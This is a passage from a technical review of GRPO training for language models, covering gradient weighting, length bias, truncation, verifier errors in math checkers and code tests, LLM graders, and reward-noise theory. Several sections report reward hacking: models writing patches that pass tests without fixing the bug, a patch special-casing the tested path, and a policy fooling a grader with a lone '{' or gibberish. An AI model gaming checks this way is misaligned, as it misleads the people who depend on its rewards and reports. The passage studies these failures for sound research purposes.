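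The same paper also tried to recover a signal from the wasted groups. When all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, it adds made-up rewards to the calculation of the mean and standard deviation, so that the real rollouts get nonzero advantages. In a group of wrong answers, a few small positive rewards raise the mean, and training then makes all the wrong answers less likely. This improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points over GRPO, which suggests that losing these groups does hurt accuracy. But the GRPO baseline looks weak, because training on 500 MATH problems lowered the GSM8K scores of all six models by between 6 and 30 points. Part of the gain may therefore come from repairing an unusually poor run.

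Dividing by the standard deviation raises a different issue in groups whose answers are almost all right or almost all wrong. Liu and colleagues remove this division in a variant called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"). Verma goes further and warns that prompts with such lopsided groups get the most emphasis and those with evenly split groups the least. This is true of the lone right or wrong answer in a lopsided group, but not of the group as a whole.

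Bay and Yearick show this with a short derivation. Let k of G rollouts be right, let s₊ be the average direction that makes the right responses more likely, and let s₋ be the same for the wrong ones. Each right response has advantage (1 − k/G)/σ and each wrong one has −(k/G)/σ, where σ = √(k(G−k))/G is the standard deviation of the marks. Adding up all G contributions and dividing by G gives

update = σ(s₊ − s₋).

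The update is therefore largest when a group is evenly split between right and wrong responses. Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, so its update scales with σ² instead of σ, which further shrinks the updates from lopsided groups. For a given contrast between right and wrong responses, a group of eight with one success gets 66% of the update of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

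It is unclear whether the extra weight does harm. On Big-Math, the division raises the share of the gradient that goes to extremely easy or hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. The extra weight helped in Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, where GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. *Tricks or Traps?* found that dropping the division made training steadier on easy data and made little difference on hard data. However, that experiment divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which treats all groups alike, so it does not test the weighting between groups that Dr. GRPO removes. The division cannot explain most of ByteDance's shortfall, because DAPO kept it and still reached 50 points.

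### The weak penalty on long responses

GRPO's averaging within each response, described in the first section, also affected ByteDance's runs. Many of the longest responses contained gibberish or repeated words. The averaging gave each of their tokens only a small penalty, so response length and entropy both grew in an unhealthy way. Plain GRPO can therefore push entropy too low through clipping or too high by penalizing gibberish too weakly.

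DAPO's token-level loss instead divides by the total number of tokens, so every token counts equally. In a group with 15 responses of 2,000 tokens and one of 20,000, GRPO gives the long response about 6% of the total weight, while the token-level loss gives it 40%. The larger weight is enough to discourage rambling, but it also lets one response dominate the group.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by length. Liu and colleagues found it in several popular implementations of PPO, some older than GRPO, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where all sequences have the same length and the division does no harm. In a related experiment from *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on right ones.

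Correcting the bias seems to save tokens more reliably than it improves accuracy. Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing longer and longer, but reasoning performance stayed about the same. ByteDance credits the token-level loss with only one point on AIME, but also with steadier training and healthier growth in length. In *Tricks or Traps?*, the benefit depended on the starting model. The token-level loss helped the 8-billion-parameter base model learn faster and reach a higher peak accuracy, especially on hard data. For the aligned version, GRPO's original averaging worked better in most tests.

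### Responses cut off at the limit

By default, ByteDance gave a punitive reward to any response that reached the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. The verifier's result is accurate, since such a response contains no correct final answer, but the reward is noisy in the sense that it does not distinguish sound but unfinished reasoning from endless repetition.

The team tried two remedies. Overlong filtering leaves cut-off responses out of the loss, which made training much steadier. Soft overlong punishment instead lowers the reward as a response approaches the length limit. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480. Before the penalty, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

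Later evidence suggests that filtering helps mainly when the response-length limit is short. *Tricks or Traps?* found large benefits with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and much smaller ones at 20,000. Many of the responses cut off at the lower limit contained reasoning that was still productive, while most of those cut off at the higher limit were repetitive or failed to stop, so punishing them was reasonable. ByteDance's score rose by six points when it added filtering, even though its limit was close to the higher value. Differences in model size and generation may explain the conflict, but the six points are an uncertain estimate of the harm done by truncation.

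ByteDance left filtering out of most of its experiments, including the best one, because it overlaps with the soft punishment. This explanation comes from verl's *Recipe* (2025) page on DAPO, which members of the team wrote. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze (2026) objects to filtering on principle because users of the finished model also see its overlong responses, and a filter removes any pressure against them. The concern is reasonable, but *Tricks or Traps?* observed the opposite in at least one case. Instruction-tuned models trained with the filter had a smaller share of endless repetition among their cut-off responses.

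### How much each remedy contributed

ByteDance reports the remedies as a series of additions, each with its score on AIME 2024:

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | +2 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling (DAPO) | 50 | +8 |

Each figure in the last column measures what a remedy added to the versions above it, so the largest figures, for zero-gradient groups and then truncation, don't necessarily identify GRPO's worst faults. The figures depend on the order in which the remedies were added, and the table shows only one of 120 possible orders for the five. If two remedies address the same problem, the gain they share is counted under the earlier one, and if one works only in the presence of another, the gain is counted under the later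 one.

The soft punishment and dynamic sampling could interact in this way. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right and one is slightly longer than 16,384 tokens. Without the penalty, the group has zero gradient. With it, the rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference, so the long answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26 each, however small the penalty. Dynamic sampling removes this group because it selects by correctness, not by the final reward. Some of dynamic sampling's eight-point gain may therefore come from undoing a side effect of the soft punishment.

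The documentation of verl provides a partial check, with three runs of the same model:

| Version | Score in the original paper | Score in verl's runs |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO without token-level loss or dynamic sampling | 41 | 44 |
| DAPO without dynamic sampling | 42 | 50 |
| Full DAPO | 50 | 52 |

Together, the token-level loss and dynamic sampling add nine points in the paper and eight in verl's runs. The token-level loss adds one point in the paper and six in verl's runs, while dynamic sampling adds eight in the paper and two in verl's. The comparison is imperfect because the 44-point run used different processors and an older software version. The people who ran verl's experiments also worked on the paper. None of verl's three runs repeats plain GRPO, so the 30-point baseline still rests on ByteDance's original report.

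Chance could explain the smaller steps. ByteDance sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, or 960 answers per score. At an accuracy of 40%, this sampling gives a standard error of at most 1.6 points for each score and at most 2.2 points for the difference between two scores. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. The steps of one, two and three points are therefore hard to distinguish from zero or from one another, but the full rise of 20 points is far too large to be sampling error in the evaluation.

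Other comparisons suggest that the best remedies depend on the model and the task. *Tricks or Traps?* combined the token-level loss with an advantage that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This combination, called Lite PPO, outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on average across six mathematical benchmarks, without dynamic sampling or Clip-Higher. In the trillion-parameter comparison described earlier, *Ring-Zero* found plain GRPO slower than DAPO but more stable, so the instability ByteDance saw does not carry over to every large model.

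### A collapse on geometry problems

ByteDance's plain GRPO run stalled, but GRPO can also fail more abruptly. In *EFRame*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, on a set of geometry problems called Geometry3K (Geo3k). Late in one run, the reward dropped sharply while the gradient and the entropy spiked. The policy became erratic rather than repetitive, which is close to the opposite of entropy collapse.

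Wang and colleagues name zero-gradient groups, in which every answer gets the same reward, as one contributing factor, because a batch with fewer mixed groups has a noisier gradient. Zero-gradient groups are more likely with their group size of five than with ByteDance's 16. On a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, the chance of a zero-gradient group is 59% with five answers and 19% with 16.

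Their own method, EFRame, samples another 20 responses whenever all five answers to a prompt are wrong, using a higher temperature, which makes sampling more varied. It keeps only the right answers from this second batch and reuses them in later updates. EFRame avoided collapse in their experiments and reached 55.24% accuracy on Geometry3K, compared with 50.75% for GRPO and 38.44% for the untrained starting model. When the method sampled the additional answers but did not reuse the right ones, entropy became too high and accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO.

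These results do not show what caused the collapse, since EFRame changes several things at once. DAPO's results on the same problems weaken the case that zero-gradient groups alone were responsible. DAPO is designed to discard such groups, but Wang and colleagues still occasionally saw collapses with it, and its accuracy of 49.09% was slightly below plain GRPO's.

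## Where graders of mathematics and code go wrong

The failures described so far can occur even when the verifier grades every answer correctly. When verifiers make mistakes, whether they tend to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on the kind of verifier. Programs that compare mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones, while test suites for code often accept incorrect programs. Language models used as graders are usually too lenient as well.

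### Three steps from response to mark

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes its notation, and compares it with the answer key. An error at any of these steps can give a correct answer a reward of 0, for example when the response ends in 1/2 and the key has 0.5.

Extraction works only if the response has the expected format, often a box written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for formulas. If the model writes "The answer is 1/2" without a box, the checker may find no answer or pick up a different number. Checkers can also reject correct answers that are boxed. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers on boxed versions of the reference answers. Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of them in its default configuration, but only 8.0% when set to read plain expressions. A string normalizer derived from DeepSeek's mathematics code accepted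 none, because it leaves extraction to another program. Xin doesn't count these results as defects, but a developer who combines the wrong components will still reject many right answers.

Normalization removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces. Both configurations of Math-Verify accepted 1/2 written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a period or a line break.

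A checker that compares answers as text treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different, and the string normalizer rejected 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals. A checker that calculates both values finds them equal, but it needs some tolerance because a decimal such as 0.33333 is only close to 1/3. That tolerance can make it accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one if the key was at least 10,000, but none if the key was smaller.

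The same checker crashed on every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3. If the training code converts a crash into a 0, the policy gets the same signal as for a wrong answer.

### How often checkers reject right answers

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured these errors. They sampled four responses to each problem in Big-Math from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and kept the 226,000 that contained a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, a widely used checker. Two language models reviewed these responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be right. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of those by hand and found only one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the response or the answer key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

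The 38.5% is the share of Prime Verifier's rejections that were wrong, although the abstract of *TinyV* loosely describes it as a share of all responses. Prime Verifier rejected a much smaller share of the right answers. Big-Math has about 250,000 problems, so there were about a million responses. If nearly all of them had a boxed answer, Prime Verifier accepted about 774,000 and wrongly rejected 87,000, which is about 10% of the right answers. The rate was higher if many responses had no boxed answer.

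Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar rate more directly. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets, sampled responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label each response as right or wrong. These labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three rule-based checkers rejected an average of 14% of the right answers, while more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. The share of right answers they rejected rose to 22% on one of the harder mathematical sets and above 40% on general science questions.

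Xin's audit instead removes the model from the measurement. It starts from 4,990 reference answers and rewrites them in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection is an error and nobody has to judge it. With other rewrites that do change the meaning, the audit covers 307,420 verdicts. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite that it should handle by design, and acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. These percentages therefore cover somewhat different rewrites. The published counts also allow an estimate for all 31,266 rewrites:

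| Checker | Accepted, rewrites it should handle | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% |

The normalizer always rejected sets and unreduced fractions, so its lead over the second checker disappears once the table includes them. In Math-Verify's default configuration, 93.0% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, which should be easy to fix.

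These rates do not carry over directly to training, because real responses contain such variants in different proportions. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared four simpler rule-based checkers on about 200,000 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Switching from one checker to another changed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Most of the responses had cleanly boxed answers, on which the checkers agreed. A developer can read a sample of rejected responses to see whether a checker is rejecting many correct answers. Hand checks can also guide the choice of checker. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) examined several on a small set of problems and dropped two.

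### Wrong answer keys and errors shared by a group

A wrong answer key causes both kinds of error, because even a perfect comparison will reject the right answer and accept the wrong one in the key. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, were wrong. They also cite a study that collected model answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately wrong keys, and then found that 16.4% of them were right. Some had been rejected because the original key was incomplete, and others because the checker didn't recognize an equivalent answer. The Skywork team warns that even a correct key can become wrong if parsing alters the expression it contains.

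A wrong key affects every rollout in a group. Formatting errors often do as well, because the same policy tends to write its answers to a question in the same form. In the second study, Xin measured how strongly errors cluster in 24,998 groups of eight. The correlation between the errors of two rollouts in the same group was 0.530, where 0 means no clustering and 1 means that the checker errs on either all the rollouts in a group or none. By the formula for correlated samples, eight such marks carry as much information as

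8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) ≈ 1.70

independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

Question difficulty may explain part of the clustering. If the policy always gets a question wrong, the grader has no right answers to reject, so the group has no false negatives, whatever its format. Xin acknowledges this but does not separate the effect of difficulty from that of format.

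The effect of checker errors on GRPO depends on how they cluster within a group. If the checker rejects every right answer in a group, the group has zero gradient, and a question that the policy can solve looks like one that is too hard. If the checker rejects only some right answers, the policy also learns which notation passes. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, two correctly answer 0.5, two write the same answer as 1/2, and four are wrong. If the checker accepts only 0.5, those two responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training then penalizes 1/2 as much as a wrong answer, and part of the rise in the reward curve comes from the policy changing its notation rather than improving at mathematics.

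### Tests that pass wrong programs or fail right ones

Test suites miss bugs that appear only on inputs they leave out. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated that the false-positive rate for its programming problems fell from 62% to 4% after its developers generated more tests and filtered the problems.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for gaps in the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. A language model received the bug report, the tests and part of the reference fix, and tried to write a patch that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, so the rate depends on the model as well as the tests. A patch can behave differently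 from the reference without being wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

A policy in training doesn't normally see the reference fix, so Rajan's audit of existing training data is probably more informative. It covers 873 patches that had passed their tests and were used to train an open coding model. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and adding a second reviewing model gave a combined range of 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person checked these verdicts. One of the patches judged wrong contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked.

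Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but each new test may itself be wrong. If each of 100 tests has a 0.1% chance of rejecting a particular correct program, that program fails the suite about 10% of the time. Tests written by models can have far higher error rates. In Rajan's experiment, a model wrote tests to reject known wrong patches, and 61.9% of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. The bugs in these tests included wrong import paths and an assertion that required the opposite of the documented behavior.

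Older test suites also reject some correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the correct solutions supplied with 122 problems in CodeContests, the dataset released with AlphaCode, and found that some of these solutions failed the tests for 35 problems. Some failed because the problem allows several outputs but the test expects one, and others because generated inputs were malformed. *CodeContests+* (2025) therefore evaluates each suite on submissions known to be correct and on submissions known to be wrong. Better tests can reduce both the rejection of correct programs and the acceptance of wrong ones. The test generator in *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) raised the share of accepted programs that were correct by 11.23 percentage points, and the share of correct programs that were accepted by 11.03 points.

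Other errors change from one run of the tests to the next. Example code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a 0 if the tests take longer than three seconds, so a correct program can score 0 on an overloaded machine. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) ran each task's reference fix three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and discarded every task whose results varied. This removed 166 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of software bugs. Most of the tests in those tasks depended on the order in which Python listed a set's elements, on randomized hashing, or on time zones.

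Even a low rate of such failures affects GRPO, because it creates reward differences within groups that should have none. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct and each has a 5% chance of failing by accident. At least one program then fails in 34% of such groups. If exactly one fails, that correct program gets an advantage of −2.65.

### A training run with leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how sparse test coverage affects training. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which provides about 105 extra tests per task. One set of runs used the original tests for reward, and the other used only the extra tests. Both sets trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on the same 250 tasks, for 400 steps and with five seeds. Zhang chose the main analysis in advance.

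Runs trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than runs trained on the stricter tests. On 292 held-out tasks, with extra tests used to score both sets of runs, the models trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The looser original tests therefore inflated the reward curve but had no detectable effect on held-out accuracy.

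The policy also did not learn to exploit the leak. Of the untrained model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. During training, this share was 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. Zhang attributes this to the fact that a wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a right program in the same group, so training does not favor it. The positive advantage goes entirely to wrong code only when every passing program in a group is a false positive, which happened in 11.9% of groups with at least one pass. Even then, there may be no single trick to reinforce. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different.

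The leak is smaller than 8.37 points because the extra tests are also sometimes wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, mismatched conventions or time limits. So the experiment compares a suite with many false positives to one with more false negatives. The result also applies only to small models and short runs, although an extension to 800 steps found no growth in false positives either.

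*HARDTESTGEN* reports that better tests did produce better coding models after reinforcement learning. The difference may arise because its problems come from programming competitions, where subtle bugs and slow algorithms probably matter more than in short Python tasks.

Zhang also found a low-compute way to locate leaks before training. The method takes 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculates what share of those that pass the original tests fail the extra ones. This share predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

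### Language models as graders

A language model can recognize that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer without a rule for every unit. The cost is usually more false positives. Gupta and Joshi quote these rates from studies of three graders:

| Grader | Test material | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
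| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | Sets with artificially altered wrong answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Rule-based checkers and language-model graders probably err differently because they accept answers on different grounds. A rule-based checker accepts an answer only when it can establish a match with the key, so anything its programmers did not foresee gets a 0, and few wrong answers match by accident. A language model judges the whole text, so its verdict can be swayed by irrelevant text or by a wrong answer's close resemblance to a right one.

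This also helps explain the exceptions. A test suite follows fixed rules but often accepts wrong programs, because passing three tests is much weaker evidence of correctness than matching an answer key. Model-written tests often reject correct programs because they require details that a correct solution need not have. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. The low false-positive rate of AceMath-7B-RM is harder to explain. It may be partly due to the test material, since artificially altered answers could be easier to recognize as wrong than a model's natural mistakes.

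Many developers combine rule-based and language-model graders, calling the language model only when the rules reject an answer. Huang and colleagues tested language models on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. About 17% of these answers were right. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model not trained for grading accepted 59% of the right answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. The best model trained for grading accepted 86% of the right answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right.

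### Training with better graders

Xu and colleagues used such a combination in training, with TinyV, a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, reviewing whatever Prime Verifier rejected. Adding TinyV slowed training by only about 6%. Without it, false negatives affected about 20% of rollouts. Early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no rollouts for 50% of prompts, whereas the reviewing models accepted none for 35%, so about 15% of prompts looked unsolvable only because of Prime Verifier's errors.

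With TinyV, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.82% to 54.46% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.17% to 59.97% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues assembled from questions with hard-to-check answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. These gains may be underestimates, because Prime Verifier graded the three benchmarks and could still reject notation that TinyV had allowed. But the training questions were known to produce false negatives, so training on a typical dataset would probably benefit less. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also finds that a strong model grader matters most when the answers are hard to check.

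Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematical dataset DeepScaleR. With Math-Verify alone, the model's best average score on six benchmarks was 55.0. Adding an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as a second verification stage raised this to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%.

They then fine-tuned that second-stage grader. On fixed data, the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. It did worse in training, where the best benchmark score was 55.6. After about 450 steps, the training reward surged while the scores GPT-4o gave the policy's responses fell steeply, so the run diverged and then collapsed, in the terms used earlier. The policy had learned to output a lone symbol such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the grader accepted.

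Accuracy on fixed data did not reveal the problem because that data came from models' genuine attempts to answer the questions. The published figures imply that the fine-tuned grader accepted only about 2% of the wrong DeepScaleR answers it was given. But this average does not show how the grader treats a lone bracket, which almost never occurs in such data. Once a policy finds an input that the grader accepts, it can produce that input every time.

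Huang and colleagues next tested graders directly with 13 kinds of fake answer. Meaningless symbols fooled the fine-tuned grader 29.5% of the time and the untuned one 23.6%, although no policy had exploited the untuned grader in training. The researchers suggest that the policy was too weak to discover this flaw. Chance may also have played a part, since a similar policy discovered that "{" fooled the fine-tuned grader.

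The grader xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, was much harder to fool. The main kinds of fake answer succeeded at most 1.1% of the time against its 3-billion-parameter version. When that version supplied the reward in training, its marks stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on average and the run did not collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict.

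Model graders can also replace unit tests. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) had a language model predict whether each MBPP test would pass instead of running it. The policy's average score on held-out problems started at 0.487 and reached 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both graders helped, but scores levelled off much lower with the smaller one. Each grader was tested in only one run, and the two differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number.

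### Why error rates change during training

A grader's error rate may change during training. As the policy improves, it solves harder questions, whose answers tend to be more complex and harder to match with the key. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted a smaller share of right answers from stronger models. They compared different models, so their result only suggests what would happen to a single policy during training.

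Even if the error rate stays constant, its effects change as the policy improves. If a checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, about 4% of the answers it scores 0 are right when the policy is right 30% of the time. That share rises to 47% when the policy is right 90% of the time. The training reward also cannot rise above 0.90, which can look like a plateau even if the policy has become perfect.

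Training can also lower the false-negative rate, because the policy gradually adopts the notation that the checker accepts. *TinyV* does not show which effect is stronger. It reports that the share of questions with at least one false negative rose steadily to about half by the end of training, and suggests that the policy was exploring more varied formats. But this share is cumulative, so it could not have fallen.

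Better models make more convincing mistakes, which raises the risk of false positives. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which graders without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

The reward curve doesn't generally reveal such a change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that the information normally available during training is, in general, not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Detecting them takes independent checks on at least some of the responses. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark responses to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint, and so could tell that the surge after step 450 was false.

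## Experiments that flip rewards at random

To measure how marking errors affect training, researchers often take an accurate verifier and flip some of its marks at random. They then know exactly how often the marks are wrong, and they can score the trained model with the unaltered verifier. The chance of an error depends only on whether a response is right, so the policy cannot learn to trigger errors. The published results seem to conflict. Random errors only slow learning in some experiments but leave the model clearly worse in others.

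### From error rates to advantages

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how random errors change GRPO's updates. Take one prompt, and let b be the share of the policy's responses to it that are wrong. The verifier rejects a right response with probability FN and accepts a wrong one with probability FP. The average mark is then

q = (1 − b)(1 − FN) + b × FP = (1 − FN) − J × b

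where J = 1 − FN − FP. This number, called Youden's J, is the share of right responses that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones that it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often.

The standard deviation of the marks is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A right response gets an average mark of 1 − FN, which is J × b above q. A wrong one gets FP, which is J × (1 − b) below q. GRPO divides both differences by σ, so the average advantage of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by

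J × b/σ + J × (1 − b)/σ = J/σ.

Suppose that half the responses are wrong, and the verifier rejects 10% of the correct responses and accepts 30% of the wrong ones. Then J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, the average mark is 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the standard deviation of the marks, σ, is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49. The advantage gap between correct and wrong responses is 0.6/0.49 = 1.22. With an error-free verifier it would be 1/0.5 = 2, so the policy learns at about 61% of the speed it would without verifier errors.

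To get from the gap to a learning curve, Rad and colleagues describe the policy by one adjustable number, the log-odds of a wrong response. An update lowers the log-odds in proportion to the gap and to b(1 − b), because there is little to compare when nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Converting log-odds back into a share brings in b(1 − b) a second time, since a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves. With learning rate η, the share of wrong responses changes at the rate

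db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [b(1 − b)]².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong responses rises or falls. The share shrinks toward 0 when J is positive and grows toward 1 when J is negative. When J is zero, the policy only drifts by chance. The equation assumes very large groups, small steps and no KL penalty. Rad and colleagues also show that clipping does not change the equation to first order, and that allowing for several kinds of right and wrong answers changes the speed but not the direction.

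On this account a noisy run with positive J ends up where a clean run does, only later. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That is a rule of thumb, because σ also depends on how hard the question is for the policy. Their formula gives these speeds relative to clean training:

| Share of responses that are wrong | 30% false positives, 10% false negatives | 30% false positives only | 30% false negatives only |
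|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 32% | 83% |
| 50% | 61% | 73% | 73% |
| 5% | 39% | 83% | 32% |

False positives do the most harm on hard questions, where wrong responses that pass outnumber the few correct ones, and false negatives do the most harm on questions the policy has nearly mastered. False negatives also slow the last stage of learning. Without them, the share of wrong responses eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time, so training must run about 3.2 times as long to cut that share tenfold. With any false negatives, the share falls as 1/t, so the same cut requires training ten times as long, and progress that slow is hard to tell from a plateau.

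### The test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran the unit tests and flipped each program's result independently at fixed rates. Training used groups of eight and no KL penalty, with five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. The accuracies below are for 594 held-out problems, on which the untrained model scored 12.8%.

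| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. The claim that the endpoints are equal is much less secure, because every run with positive J stopped before reaching any limit. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the final level an open question.

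The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives reduced the gain more than false negatives did here. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-stage rates, but those rates favor the run with 70% false positives, which did worse. The early stage explains the difference better. If every question had the untrained model's average success rate, the formula would give 52% of clean speed for the run with 70% false negatives and 23% for the run with 70% false positives. The actual gains were 40% and 23% of the clean gain. The match is loose, though, because the same calculation gives 52% for the run with J = 0.7, which achieved 73%.

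The bottom row, where J = −0.1, is harder to explain. The policy should get worse at only about 7% of the speed at which clean training improves it, yet it lost more accuracy than the clean run gained. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating policy writes longer responses, some of which hit the 4,000-token limit and score 0. That would add false negatives and push J further below zero.

### One flip in a lopsided group

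The theory averages over very large groups, but in a group of eight a single flipped reward can dominate the update. If all eight responses are wrong, the gradient should be zero. A single false positive gives that response an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so the policy takes a strong step toward a wrong answer. With a 10% false-positive rate, 57% of all-wrong groups contain at least one false positive.

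*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen et al., 2025) measures the damage from a false positive by adding up the absolute changes in all eight advantages. Its formula gives 5.29 when the false positive is the group's only pass and 3.55 when it turns three passes into four. The paper is mainly about right answers reached by faulty reasoning, but the algebra is the same for any undeserved pass.

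Their remedy, S-GRPO (Stable GRPO), multiplies every advantage in a group by a weight. The developer assumes that each mark has been flipped with probability f. If a share m of the group passed, the estimated true share is t = (m − f)/(1 − 2f), limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the weight is

w = (1 − 2f) × √( t(1 − t) / (m(1 − m)) ).

This weight is the correlation between the observed marks and the true ones, and it minimizes the expected squared error of the weighted advantages. For f = 0.10, an evenly split group of eight gets a weight of 0.80. A group with one pass gets 0.42, which cuts the advantage of a lone false positive from 2.65 to 1.11. For f = 0.15, the group with one pass gets a weight of zero, because flips alone would produce more than one pass in eight on average. The policy then also learns nothing from its first real success on a hard question, which GRPO would have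 rewarded strongly.

Shen and colleagues flipped rewards at random while training on mathematics problems. With 10% flipped, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20% flipped, GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept learning. They describe a failure to start learning, although they call it a collapse. Flipping 20% of rewards leaves J at 0.6, for which the theory predicts slow learning, and 100 steps is a short trial. Rad and colleagues trained 14 times as long.

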